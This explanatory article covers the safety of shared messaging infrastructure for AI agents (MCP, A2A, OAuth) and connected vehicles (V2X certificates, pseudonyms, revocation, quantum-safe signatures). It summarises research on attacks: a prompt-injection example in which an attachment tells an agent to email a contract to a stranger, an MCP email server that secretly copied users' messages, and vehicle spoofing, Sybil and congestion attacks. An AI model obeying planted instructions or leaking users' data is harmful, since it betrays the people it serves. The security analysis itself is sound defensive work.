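# Safety of the shared infrastructure through which machine agents communicate

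## What is shared infrastructure for machine agents, and why does it matter for safety?

Shared infrastructure for machine agents consists of the protocols, certificate systems, registries and software libraries that they use to exchange messages. A machine agent is a vehicle, program or AI system that acts on messages without a person approving each step. Examples include a car that brakes when the car ahead broadcasts a warning, and a program that buys a ticket when another program tells it to "book the cheapest flight to Oslo". How safely each behaves depends on its own design, the messages it receives and the shared infrastructure that carries them.

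Road vehicles and AI agents are the two main cases. Vehicles use V2X (vehicle-to-everything), radio through which cars, traffic signals and other road users broadcast short messages about where they are and what they are doing. Engineers have worked on its standards since the early 2000s. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as AI systems that can plan and carry out interactions in open-ended environments, such as making phone calls or buying goods online. These agents communicate mainly through two open protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), lets one agent find another and delegate work to it.

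### Protocols, specifications and layers

A protocol is a set of agreed rules for the form, order and meaning of messages. The best-known example is TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that has carried internet traffic since the early 1980s. Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026), in *From TCP/IP to MCP*, point out that protocols and standards are hard to separate in practice, because a protocol often becomes the standard by being widely adopted. The law usually doesn't require developers to follow a protocol. They follow it because everyone they want to connect to already does, which gives whoever writes the rules a good deal of power without any formal authority.

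The rules are written in a document called the specification. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defined the terms that many specifications still use to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may ignore for a good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional, and software without the option still has to work with software that has it. Which word a specification uses can affect how safe a system is. MCP's March 2025 specification, for example, introduced authorisation (the check on what a connecting program is allowed to do) as an optional feature, so two servers could both conform while only one checked. Bradner warned that the security effects of skipping a requirement may be "very subtle", and that most developers lack the experience that led the specification's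 writers to include it.

Agents share several layers of this infrastructure at once. Suppose a company's purchasing agent is ordering printer paper from a supplier's agent. Transport moves the bytes between them over an ordinary web connection. Identity establishes which organisation is responsible for the supplier's agent. Discovery lets the purchasing agent learn that the supplier's agent exists and takes orders; *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) compares the equivalent step in MCP to plugging in a USB device, when the computer queries what the device is and what it can do. The message format specifies how to write an order and report progress on it. Most developers install a software library that implements the protocol instead of writing all this code themselves, and they may find tools or agents through a registry, a catalogue of what is available.

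Different groups standardise these layers separately. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is because each layer solves a different problem. Vehicles have a similar but smaller stack. A car needs radio, certificates and a message format, but hardly any discovery, because a broadcast reaches every receiver in range. In both stacks, a flaw in one layer can affect every agent that relies on it, whichever company built the agent.

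### The arithmetic of connections

Developers accept this dependence mostly because it saves work. Without a common protocol, every pairing of an agent with a tool needs its own connector, so N agents and M tools need N × M connectors. With a common protocol, each agent and each tool implements the rules once, which takes only N + M implementations. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which 50 agents and 200 tools need 10,000 custom connectors without a standard and 250 adapters with one, a fortieth as many. The advantage grows with the size of the system. The number falls 14-fold for 20 agents and 50 tools (1,000 to 70), and more than 80-fold for 100 agents and 500 tools (50,000 to 600). Connectors multiply in the same way when agents exchange messages directly, since 50 mutually incompatible agents form 1,225 pairs.

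The sum slightly overstates the benefit because it assumes a single protocol, and there are several. An organisation that uses both MCP and A2A has to build adapters between them, and *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes how a new version of one protocol can force a chain of changes in those adapters. A common format also doesn't settle what a request means. MCP "standardizes interoperability rather than meaning" (*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, 2026). Two storage tools could both offer a correctly formatted "delete" command, but one might move the file to a recycle bin while the other erases it permanently.

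Even so, there is a strong incentive to adopt a shared protocol, because each new adopter makes it more useful to the next. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 potential MCP servers (small programs that offer tools to agents) in February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's release. The internet took roughly two decades to connect a comparable number of computers. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports over 110 million MCP downloads a month, including repeat downloads, and more than 150 organisations that support A2A.

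The saving also creates a safety risk. Ten thousand separately written connectors probably contain thousands of different mistakes, most of which harm only one pairing. If 250 adapters share a few libraries, there are fewer opportunities for mistakes and far more people looking for them, but a mistake they miss will be in nearly every adapter.

### Who sent it, was it altered, and is it true?

An agent needs some reason to believe a message from a stranger. For example, a car may receive the broadcast "stopped in the left lane at kilometre 14" from a car ahead. Cryptography supplies part of the reason to believe it.

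The first car has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign the message, it runs the text through a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short digest of fixed length. It then combines the digest with the private key to produce a digital signature, and sends the message and signature together. The second car computes a digest from the message it received and uses the public key to check that the digest and signature match. If someone has changed "14" to "15" on the way, the digest will be different and the check will fail. Because only the private key can produce a signature that passes, the message must have come from whoever holds that key.

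The signature alone does not show who holds the private key. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which sets the US government's rules for such signatures, notes that anyone with a working key pair can sign a message and claim that the signer was the President of the United States. A trusted body called a certificate authority can therefore issue a certificate, which is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to an approved sender. According to NIST's glossary, the certificate can also specify how the key may be used and for how long. The second car only needs to have the authority's public key in advance. It checks the authority's signature on the certificate, takes the first car's public key from it, and uses that key to check the first car's signature on the message. This lets millions of vehicles that have never met recognise each other, provided that the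 authority approves the right senders and the private keys stay secret.

An access token grants its holder permission to do certain things. Web services commonly issue tokens through OAuth, whose current draft is *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026). In its example, a budgeting service needs to read a customer's bank transactions. In the older arrangement, the customer hands over their bank password, which gives access to the whole account until they change it. With OAuth, the customer logs in at the bank, and the bank issues the service a short-lived token with a limited scope, such as permission to read transactions but not make transfers. The scope is a safeguard for AI agents because an agent with a read-only token can't move money even if someone tricks it into trying. MCP uses OAuth. A2A's security guidance centres on OAuth and encrypted web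 connections, and *InterSAGE* (2026) notes that the A2A specification does not yet standardise an identity for the agents themselves.

The driver behind the stopped car wants to know whether that car sent the message, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether a car is really standing in the left lane at kilometre 14. The signature and certificate can confirm the first two but not the third. If the stopped car's positioning receiver is off by one lane, or its owner has tampered with the sensors, its computer will sign a false position and the message will still pass every check.

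NIST claims only that digital signatures show who signed a message, reveal any change to it, and let the recipient prove to a third party afterwards who signed it. That proof is useful in court, but it doesn't help a driver who has half a second to brake. To judge whether a message is true, the receiver needs evidence from outside it, such as its own radar or reports from other cars.

### An earlier attempt

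Researchers in the 1990s tried to build something close to truthfulness into the protocol. *KQML as an Agent Communication Language* (Finin, Fritzson and colleagues, 1994) presented a language in which every message carries a label for the kind of act it performs, such as asking, telling or subscribing. In one example, a program asks a stock server for the price of an IBM share. The wrapper around the message's content names the receiver, the language of the query and the vocabulary it assumes. The KQML software ignores the content except to find where it begins and ends. Agents called facilitators kept a register of services and matched requests to providers, much as registries do for AI agents now.

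A standards association, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), followed with a rival language. Its messages look almost the same, and the only mandatory element is the label for the act. The two languages differ in how they formally define the acts. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) gives FIPA's definition of "inform". An agent i may inform an agent j of a statement φ only if i believes φ, written Bᵢ(φ), and does not already think that j has a view on whether φ is true. The intended effect is that j comes to believe φ too, written Bⱼ(φ).

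The specification required only that senders be sincere, and a sincere sender can be mistaken. There was also no good way to check sincerity. Many programs had no component that corresponded to a belief, and their developers relied on an intuitive reading of what "inform" meant. Labrou and colleagues called the question of conformance "as thorny as ever". They also complained that different versions of KQML generally could not exchange messages and that no common service existed where an agent could register. As of spring 1998, they knew of no published, deployed system that claimed to use FIPA's language.

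MCP and A2A start with the basic infrastructure that the older languages lacked, and they do not try to define belief. But the old difficulty remains. Xiong and colleagues observe that MCP makes it easy to standardise how an agent's tools are offered, but that trust is hard to standardise.

### How the two cases differ

A car's basic safety message has fixed fields for position, speed and heading, so a receiver can check for implausible values, such as two successive positions that imply a speed of 900 km/h. AI agents mostly exchange free text, and a harmful message can be correctly formatted. For example, a request to summarise a contract may arrive with an attachment in which one sentence tells the receiving agent to email the contract to a stranger. Bucknall and colleagues compare such attacks to phishing, which exploits the person reading an email rather than the email system. They add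 that human gullibility stays fairly constant, whereas developers replace the models inside AI agents every few months, so the weaknesses that a protocol has to handle keep changing.

V2X and A2A also work on different timescales. V2X radio works in milliseconds, and a collision warning is worthless a few seconds late, so no person can review it first. An A2A task can run for minutes or much longer and passes through stages such as submitted, working and completed. A designer can therefore add a human decision between two stages, although each pause makes delegation less convenient.

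The potential harm also differs. A false message between cars can cause a crash, while the usual damage between AI agents is digital, such as a leak, a wrong payment or a deleted database. Some of this damage can be reversed, but a leak cannot. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for sending email that worked properly for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' messages to an outside address. The difference from vehicles will be smaller wherever AI agents control physical equipment.

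### Four safety concerns

Sharing these layers exposes both kinds of agent to four dangers. The first is spoofing, in which a sender misstates who it is or what is true. Attackers could fake a packet's source address on the early internet because TCP/IP had no way to verify it. The second is that agents that depend on the same component can fail together. In April 2026, the firm OX Security disclosed that the official MCP libraries pass a launch command to the operating system without checking it. Every server built on these libraries inherits this behaviour, which Anthropic does not regard as a vulnerability. The third is that a failure can spread between connected machines. In November 1988, a self-copying program by the graduate student Robert Morris disabled over 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. The fourth is that agents may coordinate in ways that no designer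 or user specified, for example if selling agents on a marketplace learned to keep prices high without being told to.

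## How do vehicles decide which messages to trust?

A vehicle accepts a vehicle-to-everything (V2X) message if its signature and certificate are valid and the certificate has not been revoked. Most certificate systems work this way, but designing one for vehicles is harder. Vehicles can receive hundreds of messages a second from unknown senders, often without an internet connection, and a fixed identity in those messages would let anyone track a vehicle's owner.

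### One message, from sender to receiver

Suppose a car brakes hard on a city street, and a van hides it from the driver two places behind. Throughout the journey, the car's computer has broadcast a basic safety message up to ten times a second. According to *Deployment Feasibility Analysis of Post-Quantum Digital Signatures in Safety-Critical C-V2X Communication* (Abrar, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026), the core of the message is 39 bytes long and contains the car's position, speed, heading and other details of its motion.

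In the US, the IEEE 1609.2 standard sets out how the car signs this message. The computer first adds about 28 bytes, which include the type of application and the time and place of sending. It then signs the result with the private key that matches its current certificate. The signature adds 64 bytes. The signed hash covers the certificate as well as the message. Otherwise, an attacker who obtained a certificate for the sender's public key could replace the original certificate with it, and the signature would still match.

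To save radio capacity, the car attaches its 170-byte certificate to only every fifth message and an 8-byte digest to the others. A message is 301 bytes long with the certificate and 139 with the digest. Only 39 of those 139 bytes describe the car's motion.

The receiving car looks up the certificate and checks the chain of signatures from it to a root authority the car already trusts. It also checks that the certificate is still valid and permits this kind of message, that it doesn't belong to a revoked car, and that the signature matches. A car that has just come into range may receive a digest before it has the certificate. European rules let it request the missing certificate from nearby vehicles, but this causes a long delay for a car at a blind junction, because it takes at least several hundred milliseconds, according to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication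 Systems* (Yoshizawa, Singelée and colleagues, 2022).

If the message passes, the receiver compares the sender's position and speed with its own and warns the driver if a collision looks likely. In simulations by Abrar and colleagues, a message took about 52 milliseconds on average to arrive, nearly all of it spent waiting for a turn on the radio. A car at 72 km/h travels about a metre in that time.

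The designers of the US system assumed that the car would only warn the driver and never brake because of a radio message alone. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) reports a risk assessment based on this assumption. It concluded that even a successful attack on the certificate system would not directly endanger life, and that the main risk was drivers switching the system off after too many false alarms.

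That conclusion may not last. The *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of 5GAA, an industry association that promotes one of the two V2X radios, describes how car safety-rating programmes may move from warnings to interventions such as coordinated braking support. Once a car brakes automatically in response to a message, a forged message can cause a crash without fooling any driver, so the assessment would need to be redone.

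### Messages from traffic lights

A roadside unit at a junction broadcasts two kinds of message. The signal phase and timing message lists which movements have a green light and when that will change. The map message describes the lanes, so a car can identify which signal applies to it. If a car is 60 metres from the stop line and travelling at 15 metres per second, it will arrive in four seconds. If its light will turn red in two seconds, its computer can warn the driver now. To pick the right lane, the car must determine its position to within 1.5 metres, which is difficult where tall buildings disturb satellite signals.

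Roadside units sign these messages too, but they have no private owner, so they don't need to hide their identity. Each certificate lists which messages its holder may send, and an ordinary car's certificate does not cover signal timings. A vehicle that needs to prove a special right, such as permission to enter a closed road, uses a separate identification certificate and gives up its anonymity for that exchange.

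Some evidence suggests that drivers respond to such warnings. *Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Technology* (2024), a briefing from the US Department of Transportation, collects results from pilots. In Cleveland, where 24 buses received alerts about pedestrians at three junctions, drivers' reaction time fell from 1.6 to 1.3 seconds. In Columbus, Ohio, compliance with school-zone speed limits rose from 18% to 56%. These trials are small, and the department that reports them also promotes the technology.

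### Two radios without security of their own

Vehicles can send these messages over two families of radio. One, dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), is a variant of Wi-Fi whose European version is called ITS-G5. A laptop has to join a Wi-Fi network before it can communicate, but passing cars don't have time for this, so DSRC skips joining and authentication. Each car listens to the channel and transmits when it is quiet. This works less well in heavy traffic, partly because two cars that can't detect each other's signals may transmit at the same time and interfere with each other's messages to a third car between them.

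Cellular V2X (C-V2X) comes from 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile phone networks. It has a network mode, which goes through base stations, and a direct mode between vehicles. In the direct mode specified for US roads, the radio divides time into slices of one millisecond and each slice into ten subchannels. A car listens for one second, rules out the transmission slots where it hears strong signals, picks one of the rest at random, and reuses it every 100 milliseconds. After a number of transmissions, it has an 80% chance of keeping the slot; otherwise it chooses again. If two cars pick the same slot, their messages can keep colliding until one car changes slots. A signed message takes two subchannels, so at most five cars can send per millisecond, or 500 in each 100-millisecond cycle.

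The choice between DSRC and C-V2X makes little difference to security, although regulators argued over it for years and a DSRC radio can't receive C-V2X messages. A phone proves its identity to the cellular network with its SIM card, and the network then encrypts the phone's traffic and protects it from tampering. According to Rochester Institute of Technology's *Introduction to Connected Vehicle Security* (2026), the direct mode of C-V2X uses neither the SIM nor the network connection, so it has none of this protection. The 3GPP specification for the newer 5G version defines "no particular procedures" for securing direct broadcasts.

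The direct mode leaves out authentication at the radio level because it has to work in tunnels and on rural roads, where there is no network to authenticate senders, and because a car without a SIM has one less identifier to reveal. As a result, either radio will deliver a well-formed message from anyone with a transmitter. Authentication happens only in the layer above, where IEEE 1609.2 works the same way over both radios. Its signatures can't protect against jamming, which stops messages from arriving.

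### How a car gets its certificates

If a car signed every message with the same certificate, anyone with a few roadside receivers could reconstruct its journeys. The US Security Credential Management System, which Brecht and colleagues describe, therefore gives each car many pseudonym certificates, which show that it is an approved vehicle but not which one. The process has five steps:

1. **Enrolment.** In a secure setting, before the car first uses the system, the installer loads the certificates of the authorities that it should trust. An enrolment authority issues a long-term certificate that works like a passport. The car uses it to request other certificates, never to sign safety messages.
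2. **Request.** The car creates seed keys and sends the public halves to a registration authority. The request travels through a proxy that hides the car's network address.
3. **Expansion and shuffling.** The registration authority derives many public keys from the seed and turns them into requests for single certificates. It mixes these with requests from other cars, in the trial version 10,000 at a time or a day's worth.
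4. **Signing.** A pseudonym certificate authority signs each certificate without knowing which car it is for, and encrypts it so that only that car can read it.
5. **Delivery.** The registration authority bundles the encrypted certificates into weekly batches of at least 20. The car downloads them when it has a connection, and can store enough for one to three years.

The seed saves the car from generating and uploading thousands of separate keys. The car picks a secret number *a* and sends the public value A = *a*G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Calculating A from *a* is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to get back from A to *a*. The car also sends a function f, which gives a different number for each certificate *i*. The registration authority can now calculate as many public keys as it likes:

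Bᵢ = A + f(*i*)G

Only the car knows *a*, so only the car can calculate the matching private keys, *a* + f(*i*). But if the certificates contained Bᵢ, the registration authority would recognise them on the road. The pseudonym authority therefore picks a random number cᵢ for each key, encrypts it and sends it to the car. The certificate contains Bᵢ + cᵢG, and the car signs with *a* + f(*i*) + cᵢ. The designers call the keys at the three stages caterpillar, cocoon and butterfly keys.

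An earlier trial made each certificate valid for its own five-minute period, so each car would need 105,120 certificates a year. Over 95% would go unused because the average American commutes for less than an hour a day. Making 20 certificates valid for the whole week cuts the number to 1,040 a year, but it also lets anyone who extracts the keys from one car pose as 20 cars.

A car typically changes its certificate and its radio's hardware address together, about every five minutes. At that rate, twenty certificates last for 100 minutes of driving. The car then has to reuse them, which lets an observer link its journeys within the week. Yoshizawa and colleagues found that neither the US design nor the European standards set how often a car must change certificates.

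Changing certificates also gives vehicles only limited protection from tracking. In one body of research, details such as vehicle size made it possible to track up to 80% of vehicles despite the changes. For example, a new certificate does little to disguise a 15-metre lorry if it is the only one on the street.

### Keeping the authorities from tracking cars

The authorities that issue certificates could track cars more easily than any outsider, so the US design divides the information among separate organisations.

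| Organisation | What it knows | What it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Location proxy | The network address a request came from | The contents of the request |
| Registration authority | Which car asked for certificates | The contents of the finished certificates |
| Pseudonym certificate authority | The contents of each certificate | Which car receives it, and which certificates belong together |
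| Two linkage authorities | Each knows half of the data that links a car's certificates | The other half |

At least two of these organisations would have to collude to learn anything useful for tracking a car. The registration and pseudonym authorities, for example, could together match every certificate to a vehicle. The European standards don't require this degree of separation.

The system also has to issue an enormous number of certificates. Rochester Institute of Technology counts about 297 million registered vehicles in the US. At 20 certificates a week each, they would need about 309 billion a year, or roughly 9,800 every second. Brecht and colleagues believed the largest existing certificate system was one for payment cards, which issues fewer than ten billion a year. Butterfly keys shrink the requests that cars upload, but the pseudonym authority still has to sign every certificate.

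### Withdrawing a car's credentials

Cars report suspicious messages to a misbehaviour authority, which investigates and decides whether to revoke the sender's certificates. In the US design, it then publishes a certificate revocation list, and other cars reject messages from any vehicle on it. A three-year supply is 3,120 certificates per car, so listing each one would make the list unmanageable.

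The two linkage authorities solve this with a chain of hashes. Each picks a random secret for the car, then hashes each week's secret to get the next week's. It uses the weekly secret to calculate a number for each certificate, and the pseudonym authority combines the two authorities' numbers into a "linkage value" that goes into the certificate. To revoke the car, the misbehaviour authority publishes both secrets for the current week. Other cars can then calculate the revoked car's linkage values for that week and all later weeks, and recognise its certificates. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so the list doesn't reveal where the car went before its revocation.

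This reduces each revoked car to an entry of about 40 bytes. The designers assume that every car can store at least 10,000 entries, or about 400 kilobytes, which would cover only one in 30,000 US vehicles. If 1% of US vehicles were revoked, the list would be about 120 megabytes, and a car with the minimum storage could keep only the entries most relevant to it, perhaps those for its own region. Yoshizawa and colleagues point out that the US standard doesn't define which entries are relevant to which car.

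Cars also need to receive updates to the list promptly, because a car with an old list will keep accepting messages from a recently revoked sender. Brecht and colleagues suggest that cars could pass the list to each other as they drive by, and cite a simulation in which a single roadside unit supplied the whole Zurich area within a few hours.

In the standards of the European body ETSI, the equivalent of the basic safety message is the cooperative awareness message, and the equivalent of the pseudonym certificate is the authorisation ticket. A separate message warns of events such as emergency braking. To exclude a car, European authorities refuse to give it new tickets and wait for the old ones to expire, instead of using a revocation list.

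How well the European method works depends on how many certificates a car has stored. A malicious car can keep sending trusted messages until its supply runs out, which could take up to a week or up to three years, depending on how many it holds. Large supplies are still useful because an honest car with no valid certificates can't send trusted warnings at all. USDOT reports persistent trouble with expired certificates in its pilots and suggests downloading three years' worth in advance. That is reasonable in a country with revocation lists, but it would make the European method nearly useless. Both methods work best if cars go online often, either to fetch the list or to renew their certificates.

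The root authority's key could also leak. The US design handles this with a group of "electors", whose certificates every car holds from the start. If a majority sign a ballot to remove one root and approve another, cars accept the change without a visit to a garage. With five electors, the system can tolerate the loss of two. The electors can also use different kinds of cryptography from the rest of the system, which would help if someone broke the main kind.

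### Quantum-safe signatures barely fit

A large enough quantum computer could do exactly that. It could calculate private keys from public ones and forge any car's signature. Cars sold now will be on the road for about 15 years, and roadside units may last 20, so engineers want to replace the elliptic-curve signatures (ECDSA) well before such a machine exists. The difficulty is size. Abrar and colleagues compared ECDSA with three replacements that NIST has selected:

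| Scheme | Signature (bytes) | Public key (bytes) | Message with certificate (bytes) | Message with digest (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 65 | 301 | 139 |
| Falcon-512 | 666 | 897 | 1,735 | 741 |
| Dilithium-2 | 2,420 | 1,312 | 3,904 | 2,495 |
| SPHINCS+ | 7,856 | 32 | 8,060 | 7,931 |

The US profile for C-V2X allows at most 2,481 bytes in one transmission. SPHINCS+ signatures are far too large, and a message signed with Dilithium-2 exceeds the limit by 14 bytes even without its certificate. A message signed with Falcon-512 fits, but it needs four subchannels instead of two, which cuts the number of senders each cycle can hold from 500 to 200. Messages with a full certificate don't fit in those four subchannels, so the radio splits them in two, and the whole message is lost if either half fails to arrive.

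One study simulated a junction with traffic lights and measured the share of messages that reached a roadside unit. Safety applications usually require 90%. With a clear line of sight and 10 vehicles per kilometre, both signature schemes met that requirement, ECDSA with 95% and Falcon with 93%. At 20 vehicles per kilometre, which is still light traffic, ECDSA stayed at 95% but Falcon fell to 80%. Both schemes fell short of the requirement at 40 vehicles per kilometre and above.

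When buildings blocked the line of sight, neither scheme reached 90% at any distance. This is a problem for both today's system and a quantum-safe one, because radio should detect cars hidden behind buildings, which cameras can't see. The absolute figures may be too pessimistic, because the simulation covered a single junction, with retransmissions switched off and without a feature that breaks up repeated message collisions. The gap between the schemes is probably more reliable, since both ran under the same conditions.

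One compromise is to protect only the certificates. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) proposes a longer, quantum-safe certificate in every fifth message. A car would then send 1,301 bytes every half second instead of 700, by the paper's count, which assumes somewhat smaller messages than the table above. The other messages would stay at 122 bytes, too few for even a Falcon signature, so a quantum computer could presumably still forge them. Butterfly keys would need a new design too, because they rely on the same elliptic-curve mathematics.

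### What is on the road in 2026

The US has many roadside projects but few equipped cars. The federal audit office, GAO (2022), found that transportation agencies in 38 states held licences for the technology in September 2022, while few carmakers had built vehicles that could exchange safety messages. The main federal programme now spends $60 million on sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah. According to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone* (2026), the Texas and Utah sites demonstrated their systems in July and August 2026, using vehicles with factory-installed radios. During a downpour in Texas, drivers who could barely see the traffic lights still received the lights' status by radio.

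These projects are small compared with a fleet of 297 million vehicles. RCR Wireless' *DoT releases national V2X plan* reported that the Arizona site planned to connect 750 physical and virtual roadside units to about 400 vehicles for $19.6 million. Some older equipment also needs replacing. On Tennessee's I-24 corridor, 125 of the 150 roadside units used DSRC, and USDOT (2025) put the cost of converting them to C-V2X at about $1.8 million, or $14,400 each.

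Warnings between cars work only if both cars have the radio. If one car in ten has it, only about one encounter in a hundred involves two equipped cars. A message from a traffic light helps an equipped car even if no other car has the radio, so junctions are a sensible place to start.

Europe and China have put the radio into far more new cars. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) forecasts shipments of 5.7 million new vehicles with V2X. C-V2X's share of onboard units shipped rose from 57% in 2022 to 82% in 2025, as China, which uses C-V2X, rapidly overtook Europe, where equipped cars have mostly used DSRC. European countries have still not settled how the two radios should share frequencies, according to 5GAA. China issued its first national standard for direct C-V2X in 2025, and its car safety-rating programme is considering C-V2X warnings for 2027. South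 Korea's programme already awards one point out of 100 for V2X, although it relies on the manufacturer's claim that the system works.

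## What harm can one lying vehicle do?

A car with valid certificates can broadcast a false position or speed, and the message will pass every signature check. The result could be a needless warning, a traffic jam or a crash, depending on what relies on the message. Almost all the evidence comes from simulations, because testing these attacks on real traffic would put people at risk.

### One parked car can jam a junction

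The Intelligent Traffic Signal System (I-SIG), which the US Department of Transportation sponsored, times green lights using the positions and speeds that approaching cars broadcast. In tests at junctions in Arizona and California, it cut total delay by 26.6%. Delay is the extra time cars take compared with driving through at the speed limit.

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examines what one dishonest car could do to this system. It assumes that the certificate system works perfectly, so the car signs messages with its own valid certificate and lies only about its speed and position. The car doesn't need to be in traffic and could sit at a petrol station beside the junction while an ordinary laptop calculates which false data would do the most damage.

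I-SIG estimates when each car will reach the stop line and counts the arrivals for each of the junction's eight movements, such as turning left from the north. It then looks for the signal plan with the least total delay among those that leave the fewest cars unserved. A typical junction has over 100 cars, so one more should have little effect on the plan.

One lying vehicle can delay traffic because the planner plans only two stages ahead, which gives each movement just one green light per plan. The developers set this limit because the planner must finish within the shortest permitted green light, usually five to seven seconds, and the roadside computers are slow. If a car falsely claims that it will arrive long after the real queue has cleared, the planner can't leave it for a later green, so it keeps the light green for a car that isn't coming while real cars wait on the other roads.

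The researchers tried every possible lie on 873 snapshots of simulated traffic at a generic junction. The most damaging lie raised total delay in 99.9% of them, by 68.1% on average. If drivers would lose 100 hours without I-SIG, the system cuts this to 73.4 hours and the attacker raises it to 123.4, which is 23.4% more than if the city had never installed the system. The 23.4% is approximate because I-SIG's 26.6% reduction in delay and the attack's 68.1% increase come from different tests.

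With five stages, the average rise falls to 11.5%, but only if at least 95% of cars have the radio. Below that, I-SIG estimates where the cars without radios are. In each lane, it finds the farthest stopped car that is broadcasting and counts one car for every 6.56 metres between there and the stop line. An attacker who claims to be stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane therefore adds about 30 imaginary cars, and the planner gives them a long green light.

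Chen and colleagues then simulated a real junction. They filmed its traffic for an hour one afternoon in May 2017, counted the cars, and ran the attack continuously for a simulated hour. Total delay rose as follows:

| Share of cars with the radio | Planning two stages ahead | Planning five stages ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 5% |
| 75% | 62% | 182% |
| 50% | 64% | 193% |
| 25% | 46% | 133% |

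The better planner produces the highest figures because it can postpone cars to a later stage, which lets the attacker delay the same cars again. Queues in the left-turn lanes grew until they blocked the lanes beside them. In one run, about 22% of the drivers who arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute.

The study didn't test shares below 25%, and US roads are currently below that level. It also assumed that the attacker already knew the control algorithm and its settings. Later researchers relaxed this assumption by having the attacker first build an imitation of the control logic. Xiang, Niu and colleagues worked on detecting the attack in *Congestion Attack Detection in Intelligent Traffic Signal System* (2021). Chen and colleagues suggested checking cars' claims against the vehicle detectors that many cities have buried at the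 stop line, since an attacker can't easily control those.

### False speeds and false hazards

A car that lies to another car can cause a crash. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) simulated 76 kinds of attack in traffic of 1,870 cars, 150 of which changed speed automatically in response to messages. In one encounter, a stationary car reported that it was travelling at 166 km/h. The car behind was barely moving, but its software relied on the false report and requested a speed of 65 km/h. Two seconds later, that car hit the stationary one at about 24 km/h.

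In an hour of simulated traffic, there were 105 collisions when one car in five sent false speeds or related lies, compared with 66 when nobody lied. Only 17 of the 105 involved a car that was acting on a false message at the time. The simulation also switched off the usual check that keeps a car from driving into the one ahead, whereas a real car with working radar would probably have braked.

The other eight groups of attacks changed the total by between six fewer collisions and ten more. These differences could be due to chance, because the researchers used a single traffic scenario with fixed random seeds. The group that included false emergency-braking warnings had 60 collisions, fewer than with no attack, but this is weak evidence that the warnings are harmless because they produced only five speed commands in the whole run.

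Drivers might send false hazard warnings for selfish reasons. *Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* (2016) describes someone stuck in traffic who presses a button to broadcast false reports of roadworks or a wrong-way driver, hoping to clear a lane. Posing as an ambulance should be harder because it requires a special certificate, whereas ordinary cars have to be able to report hazards.

*Vcash* (2019) points out that drivers who keep receiving false warnings will pay little attention when a hazard is real, and that a faulty sensor can do the same damage as a malicious sender.

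### One car posing as many

An attacker who uses all 20 of a US car's weekly certificates at once looks like 20 cars, a trick known as a Sybil attack. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sybil-TraceGuard*, test four versions:

- **Fake traffic jam.** The attacker invents a cluster of cars in fixed formation, around itself or around a neighbour.
- **Random flood.** It sends messages at a high rate with random positions and speeds, and a new pseudonym for each one.
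- **Imitation.** It copies neighbours' messages and rebroadcasts them quickly under other identities, so the phantoms move like normal traffic.
- **Replay.** It records genuine messages and sends them again later under other identities, then switches to random movements.

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) warns that dozens or hundreds of phantom cars could set off widespread braking, or dilute a shared map until a real hazard disappears from it. An attacker with one US car would struggle to create that many. If the attacker sent ten messages a second, each under a new pseudonym, the car's 20 certificates would run out in two seconds. Hundreds of phantoms would require keys from many cars.

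Blocking a pseudonym does little good, because the attacker can continue under the next one. Xu and colleagues therefore trained a detector to trace phantom vehicles back to the radio unit that sent them, by looking for inconsistencies between identities and over time. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) instead has each car sign a record of its route, which roadside units verify.

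Both methods partly conflict with the purpose of pseudonyms. A tool that can link an attacker's pseudonyms could presumably link an honest driver's too. The linkage values in US certificates limit this risk, but they help only once the authorities suspect the right car.

### False objects in shared perception

Some newer systems let cars share what their cameras and laser scanners detect, so that a driver can learn about a pedestrian behind a lorry. A malicious car could use such a system to send false data about other road users. It could invent a car, hide a real one, or slightly change a car's reported position.

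Small false movements are the hardest to notice. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) shifted the apparent position of a real car by at most half a metre per update, with 10 to 20 updates a second. Each shift looks like an ordinary measurement error. But the victim's software tracks the car over time and predicts its path, so a series of shifts towards the victim's lane looks like the start of a lane change.

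In simulated driving, this attack caused needless braking in 9 of 12 cases. The opposite attack, which makes an approaching car appear to move away, raised the risk of collision in 4 of 10 cases. The attacker needs the victim's perception model or a similar one, which is easy to get if both cars run the same software.

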